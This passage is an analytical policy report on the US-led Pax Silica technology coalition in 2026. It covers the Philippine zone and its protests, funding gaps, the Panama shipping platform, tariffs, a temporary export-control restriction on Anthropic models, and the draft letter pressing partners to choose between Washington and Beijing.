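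The water objection is the easiest to quantify. Chip plants need very pure water and produce contaminated wastewater. The Philippine government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres a day (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). At 150 litres per person, that would cover the daily household needs of 600,000 people. Actual use could be much lower, depending on which industries come and how much water they recycle.

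Maxwell, citing the *New York Times*, also reports fears that the project could displace hundreds of Ayta, an Indigenous people of the area. The environmental group insists on the Ayta's right to give or refuse consent before any project uses their ancestral land.

The government has answered some of these objections. Bingcang said that the zone would bar heavy industry, and Rodolfo said that foreign companies would have to cover the social and environmental costs they caused, without extra subsidies. *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that Marcos questioned the opposition and stressed that he had not signed anything. Without a signed deal, the terms can still change, but the promises are hard to check. The president's office invited students to submit a position paper, while opponents asked the government to publish the draft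 agreement. Publishing the draft would be more useful, because people cannot comment on protections they have not seen.

Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila on 13 August. Much larger demonstrations followed in November, when Manila hosted both Trump and the summit of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. By then, more than 70 organisations had formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Turnout estimates range from thousands to tens of thousands, and some people were also protesting against Trump or the summit, so the crowds are only a rough measure of opposition to the zone.

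Damicog (2026), in *Regional bloc annals*, reported more than 200 arrests at the summit's opening, along with allegations of police brutality. Human Rights Watch documented the arrest of at least 245 people around the protests, including journalists. The campaign group ICHRP put the number at over 330 in *Police Brutality and Mass Arrests Ensue as ASEAN Summit Convenes in Manila*. The Human Rights Watch figure is the safest minimum. By 19 November the authorities had released 236 people pending further investigation, according to a television report that Smith cites.

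The arrests could make the project harder to carry out. Investors want terms that outlast the current government, and a deal that Marcos signs in private after jailing its opponents would be an obvious target for a successor.

### The Pax Silica Fund and its investors

The State Department said on 26 March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund, which would support critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. The department said it would work with Congress on the allocation, and it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add money.

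That announcement does not show that the fund has any money. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated, how much the department had obligated (committed through a binding agreement) or how much it had paid out. The department might not need a new appropriation if it can draw on foreign aid that Congress has already approved for broader purposes. But it would still have to set that money aside and choose recipients, and there is no confirmation that it has done either.

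Some accounts attach figures in the trillions of dollars to the consortium of investors that is supposed to join the fund. Figures that large make sense only as the total assets the investors manage, most of which are already invested elsewhere, and not as money committed to Pax Silica. By comparison, the highest projection for the Philippine zone is $70 billion.

The full $250 million would be less than one per cent of the lowest investment projection for the Philippine zone. It could still help if it paid for early studies or absorbed the first losses on a risky refinery, since private lenders often avoid both. The fund's value therefore depends on how much additional private investment it attracts. Outsiders can judge that only when the department names projects and publishes their terms.

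### The Panama shipping platform

The cargo-verification platform, which the State Department first called Pax Pass and later Silicon Highway, is a smaller project that would start in Panama. It would use cryptography to confirm that a shipment's records are genuine and AI to estimate which cargo is risky. Qualifying shipments would then be processed faster, so inspectors could spend more time on the rest.

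The department invited applications on 12 August and closed the competition on 20 August. Eight days is very little time to design a customs system for another country, and the short deadline probably favoured companies that already knew about the project.

The size of the budget is unclear. The funding notice allowed up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but the department described its proposed commitment as up to $50 million. It told applicants that this amount would cover both the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries, so Panama's share could be much smaller. The public listing showed total programme funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that this does not prove the money was unavailable. The department may not have entered an estimate, but the listing is not evidence that it had funds ready.

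Bureaucracy Times could not confirm an award, a financial commitment or the start of operations by 17 November. An award could exist without appearing in public records yet.

If the platform goes ahead, its operators will see customs declarations, cargo lists and other commercial records. Companies will want to know who can read that information and how to challenge a mistaken risk score, especially if losing trusted status means long delays at a port. Panamanian law would still govern decisions to admit or stop cargo. The department let the applicants choose the technical standard, which could make the system hard to connect with other ports' systems.

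### Kazakhstan and the Foundry School

Helberg said on *No Priors* that the Philippine zone was meant to test an idea that other countries could copy. The planned zone in Kazakhstan would be the next test. Kazakhstan's minerals make it a plausible choice, but it is landlocked and lies between Russia and China, so its exports to most of the coalition's other members would be harder to ship than goods from the Philippines. The Foundry School, planned with Stanford University, needs no foreign site. It is unclear whether the Kazakh zone or the school has a signed agreement or a budget.

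### What Congress has asked for

The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy on Pax Silica. According to Bureaucracy Times, the strategy would also cover foreign AI technology and supply chains, economic-security cooperation with other countries, and US interests. The request is in the explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, a document that tells agencies how the committee expects them to use their money.

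There is no confirmation that the request became law. Departments often follow such instructions anyway, because the same committee will decide their next budget. But a general strategy could satisfy the senators without naming any recipient or payment. A more useful report would list, for each project, the signed agreements, the money committed and spent, and the date work is due to start.

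## Keeping partners: tariffs, access to AI models, and the choice between Washington and Beijing

A country that invests in Pax Silica needs to believe that Washington will still treat it well after the next election or trade dispute. Helberg spent much of 2026 defending decisions that made this harder to believe. President Trump put tariffs on allies and threatened more, and the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two leading AI models. Then the State Department itself drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the US coalition and China's.

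### Tariffs and the February hearing

Helberg was the only witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 24 February 2026. New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* dates his testimony to 23 February, but the Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026) confirms the 24th.

The hearing came at an awkward time. In January Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. *Democratic Rep. Lieu says Trump's tariff threat on NATO allies will hurt* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu, a senior House Democrat, calling the threat "ludicrous". Trump had also imposed tariffs on Canada and called it the 51st state. On 11 February Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, forced and won a House vote to end the Canadian tariffs, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks' Resolution Terminating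 Trump Tariffs on Canada* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026).

On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. Within hours he imposed a temporary 10 per cent tariff, as Trade Representative Jamieson Greer later told the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Helberg testified four days after the ruling.

Allies complained that Washington was asking for their help while treating them as opponents. In Semafor's *Just a blip Republicans want Canada to ignore Trump*, Meeks warned that other countries were learning from Trump's treatment of Canada to "stick together" without the United States, which would lose cooperation and intelligence as a result. Some Republicans in the same article thought the quarrel would pass. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026),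 citing POLITICO, reported that the tariffs and the talk about Greenland had made European diplomats and Canada doubtful about Pax Silica. It also cited a warning from American manufacturers that broad tariffs on industrial inputs would raise their costs, a problem for a policy meant to get more factories built.

Helberg's prepared text, quoted in Ten News' *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, included the line "I did not come here today to speak to you about tariffs" and gave his subject as "survival". According to an AI-generated account, Citizen Portal's *State Department Witness Says New "Paxilica" Coalition Will Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), when he spoke he dismissed "trade data" and "compliance spreadsheets" rather than tariffs.

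Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee still brought up tariffs at their hearing. A short summary of the hearing lists the effect of tariffs on American businesses among members' concerns, along with AI export controls and coordination between agencies, but does not identify who raised each one. Young Kim, the Republican who chairs the East Asia subcommittee, supported Pax Silica in her opening remarks and wanted it to produce measurable results and outlast one administration, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rep. Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

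When questioned, Helberg defended the tariffs as a response to a worldwide "China shock". He said that China's export surplus had passed $1.2 trillion in the previous year. He argued that cheap Chinese phones, telecoms equipment and electric cars were hurting Europe and Southeast Asia, and that much of the world had no comparable tariffs to protect itself. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Witness tells House panel the U.S. should outcompete China* (2026), which is also AI-generated and does not name the witness, but Helberg was the only person who testified.

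This is a reasonable case for tariffs on Chinese goods, and many of the coalition's members also worry about Chinese overcapacity. But it does not explain tariffs on Canada, let alone a threat to punish allies over Greenland.

He also told the committee that Pax Silica countries were growing much faster than the G7. His prepared text gave growth rates of 4.7 per cent for Pax Silica countries and 1.5 per cent for the G7, while the account of his speech has 3 to 4 per cent and about 1 per cent. Neither comparison is evidence that the coalition works, because it was only ten weeks old and had just added India, one of the world's fastest-growing large economies.

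Helberg had more to offer partners in practical help. He announced a "concierge" service to advise members on adopting American AI, and up to $200 million in foreign assistance for cheap, secure devices that run American software. G42, an Emirati AI company, would test a system for tracking American technology to keep it from the wrong users. He expected early results before the end of the year.

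Governments joined despite the tariffs, but signing required little of them, so the later signatures are weak evidence that the tariffs did little damage. Helberg also cannot promise these governments tariff relief. Greer told the Senate Finance Committee in July that tariffs would remain a permanent enforcement tool, according to Legis1 (2026).

### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, and access returned on 1 July. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, the ban ended in June. The difference may only reflect a short gap between the government's decision and the return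 of service.

The second Pax Silica summit took place during the restriction, while foreigners in the audience were barred from using two of the best American models. Helberg told delegates that governments should approach AI as an opportunity and not mainly "through the lens of restriction". He did not respond when The National asked about Anthropic for its article *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. A State Department representative said that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that the coalition was based on that understanding.

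Helberg gave a fuller defence in an interview published on 16 July, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026). He said the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and had taken time to work out how to release the models safely.

The danger he described is real, because a model that finds software flaws well can help attackers as well as defenders. A short delay for officials to test such a model would be easy to justify, but the order was harder to justify because it sorted people by nationality. It treated a Japanese power company looking for flaws in its own network like a hostile hacker. The government also never specified its national security grounds, so allies could not judge whether the measure protected them.

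It was also hard to reconcile with Helberg's promise to Congress in February to resist the "extraterritorial reach" of other countries' technology rules. The cases differ legally, because Washington was regulating an American company, but that difference would have meant little to a foreign customer who lost access overnight.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States had "a real 'kill-switch'" and would use it. Aura Salla, from the parliament's largest group, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Asian technology executives used the interruption to promote their own products.

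Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American embassies talking points on 16 July, the day of Helberg's interview. The Jerusalem Post reports that the cable called the fears exaggerated and denied that the government had a "magic button". It said that "pausing narrow uses" or requiring a 30-day test before release was not a kill switch. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order.

The denial is weak because it understates what happened. The June order covered every use of the two models by every foreign national. The 30-day test comes from a separate executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to submit their models voluntarily. Rubio was right that no official could press a button and disable American technology around the world, but customers still lost the service once the government sent an order and the company obeyed it.

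Foreign governments worry more about models than about chips because of how companies deliver them. Chips are physical objects, so if Washington bans exports, a buyer in Seoul or Paris can keep using those already in its data centre for years. It can also buy extra chips in advance if it expects a ban. The ban mainly affects future purchases, so the buyer has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

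A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A ban therefore takes effect at the next request. Customers cannot stockpile the answers they will need, and prepaying gives them only a legal claim to a service the government has forbidden. Moving the servers to Europe would not help if an American company still ran them, because the company would still have to obey an American order.

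This makes the dependence one-sided in a crisis. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory chips that the United States needs, but withholding them would take weeks or months to cause harm, whereas losing access to a hosted model would harm these countries immediately.

A country can protect itself by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on its own computers. Nobody can remotely withdraw that copy, although it will gradually fall behind newer models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), these models do not have to beat the American ones as long as they are useful and available. The experts it cited blamed Washington's weak sales pitch partly on improvised export decisions. The June order worked against the purpose of Pax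 Silica by giving foreign companies a good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

### Europe's case for autonomy

In his cable, Rubio also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty", meaning measures such as forcing American companies to store data locally, pay for network use or follow local content rules. Diplomats were to present American AI as the best available and building rivals from scratch as a waste. In an editorial on the same theme, Helberg called "autarkist measures" (attempts at self-sufficiency) "backward and counterproductive".

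He had sounded friendlier in February, when he said American AI exports should support other countries' ambitions for sovereign AI, according to the Atlantic Council. The two positions are consistent only if sovereign AI means running American technology under local control, without trying to replace it.

The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program is supposed to supply that technology in complete packages. Groups of companies that qualify get help with financing, preferential export licensing and introductions to foreign buyers. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, predicts that the program will affect both Europe's efforts at autonomy and its debate about access to American models. Preferential licensing makes a purchase easier, but the buyer still depends on a license that Washington can change. In the spring,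 the Atlantic Council found that Commerce's rules also appeared to exclude foreign companies from the groups, so a European firm could only be a customer.

Helberg is right that duplicating every American product would waste European money, and a European model that few people want to use would not give Europe much autonomy. But a government can reasonably pay for a second supplier of something it cannot do without, as it does with gas. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration in late June, while the Anthropic models were still switched off, so its leaders evidently thought they could both work with Washington and reduce their dependence on it.

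The Dutch worry about losing control over their own exports. Washington has long pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of ASML's lithography machines to China, and the Biden administration coordinated its 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments. The Atlantic Council reported that in the spring of 2026 the Dutch were still resisting repeated American requests to sign the Declaration. They signed in June, but Reuters describes joint export controls as one of the coalition's aims, so they can expect more requests to restrict exports.

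### The letter about China's AI organisation

President Xi Jinping launched WAICO, China's international AI body, in July. On 14 August Michael Martina of Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both camps. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, which credits Martina's report as the original, notes that the letter never names China.

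The draft quoted in a Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" and states, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to the draft, countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's.

There is no confirmation that the department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment. Later in August, Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, reported that the letter was still unsent and was not a binding decision. The draft is good evidence of what some officials wanted, but it does not establish American policy.

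An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative to promote another. That is a fair concern when members share sensitive designs or agree on which buyers to refuse, but it is less convincing for minerals, which are just as useful whichever initiatives the producing country joins. Helberg himself said that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies" in February, after a trip on which he promoted an economic framework that included both Israel and Qatar.

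The letter also went beyond what governments had agreed to, since the Declaration does not forbid joining other bodies. Washington could still exclude a country from meetings, projects and funding, but that would be a penalty only if the projects were worth having.

Kazakhstan would face the hardest choice. Reuters called it the only country known to have joined both initiatives, and it borders China, which it can hardly risk offending. The United States admitted Kazakhstan in June for its minerals and would lose part of its supply route for them by expelling it. If Washington made an exception for Kazakhstan, other members would learn that the rule did not apply to countries with valuable exports.

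Some accounts also put Singapore in both groups, but the Reuters report contradicts them, and Singapore's membership of WAICO is unconfirmed. If it has not joined, the letter would be a request not to join rather than to leave. That could still be unwelcome, because Singapore does business with both powers and is the regional base for many American technology companies.

Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) had predicted this difficulty more than a year earlier, arguing that many states had hedged between great powers for decades and that most saw no obvious reason yet to commit to one side's AI. Kazakhstan's double membership fits that prediction. China is also offering poorer countries open models, training and help with infrastructure, so a country that chose Washington would give up some of these benefits.

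### China's response

China's embassy in Washington responded to the August report by saying it opposed the "politicizing" of trade and technology. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, then called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argued that AI depends on open-source software, production in many countries and varied markets, so excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and leave the members' own companies with fewer customers.

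The point about cost is sound, since building a second supply chain is expensive and companies that leave the Chinese market give up sales. The appeal to openness is less persuasive. China used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against Trump's tariffs, which is a large part of why other governments want alternatives. In August, Reuters reported that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. A country that turned to China for a dependable supplier could face restrictions there too.

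### Outside assessments

The Atlantic Council set three conditions for Pax Silica's success in the spring of 2026, and the initiative has made only partial progress on them so far. The Council called for a fund to refine minerals in the countries that mine them, because Australia and India could not meet the coalition's needs alone. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have since joined, which widens the supply of ore, but Washington has not yet confirmed any money for refineries there. An exclusivity rule could also push Kazakhstan out.

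The council also wanted member countries to agree to let skilled workers move between them and to recognize each other's qualifications. Helberg's planned Foundry School would help with training, but would not give a Filipino engineer the right to work in Arizona. The council's final condition was common standards, so that an AI product approved in one member country would be ready for sale in another, but the AI Opportunity Statement does not set any.

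None of these conditions would have prevented the June restriction. Washington can still suspend a product that meets a common standard. Partners would gain more from an agreed procedure for restrictions, which could include advance notice, a stated reason and continued access for hospitals and power companies. The Commerce Department would have to agree to that procedure.

In the spring, the council had praised Pax Silica for trying to build an economic order instead of telling partners not to deal with Beijing. It warned that some allies would decide whether to take part based on how the initiative handled China. The August draft moved towards telling partners to avoid Beijing. The council also argued that members must see value in the coalition "beyond the next three years", much as Kim had asked in February for something that would survive a change of president.

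Bean generally supported Pax Silica but found few tangible results by the summer, and he warned that the effort would suffer if partners did not see clear benefits. He suggested that investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, groundbreaking on a project, or a line in the US budget could restore its credibility by the first anniversary in December. Days before that anniversary, there had still been no groundbreaking at the Philippine zone.
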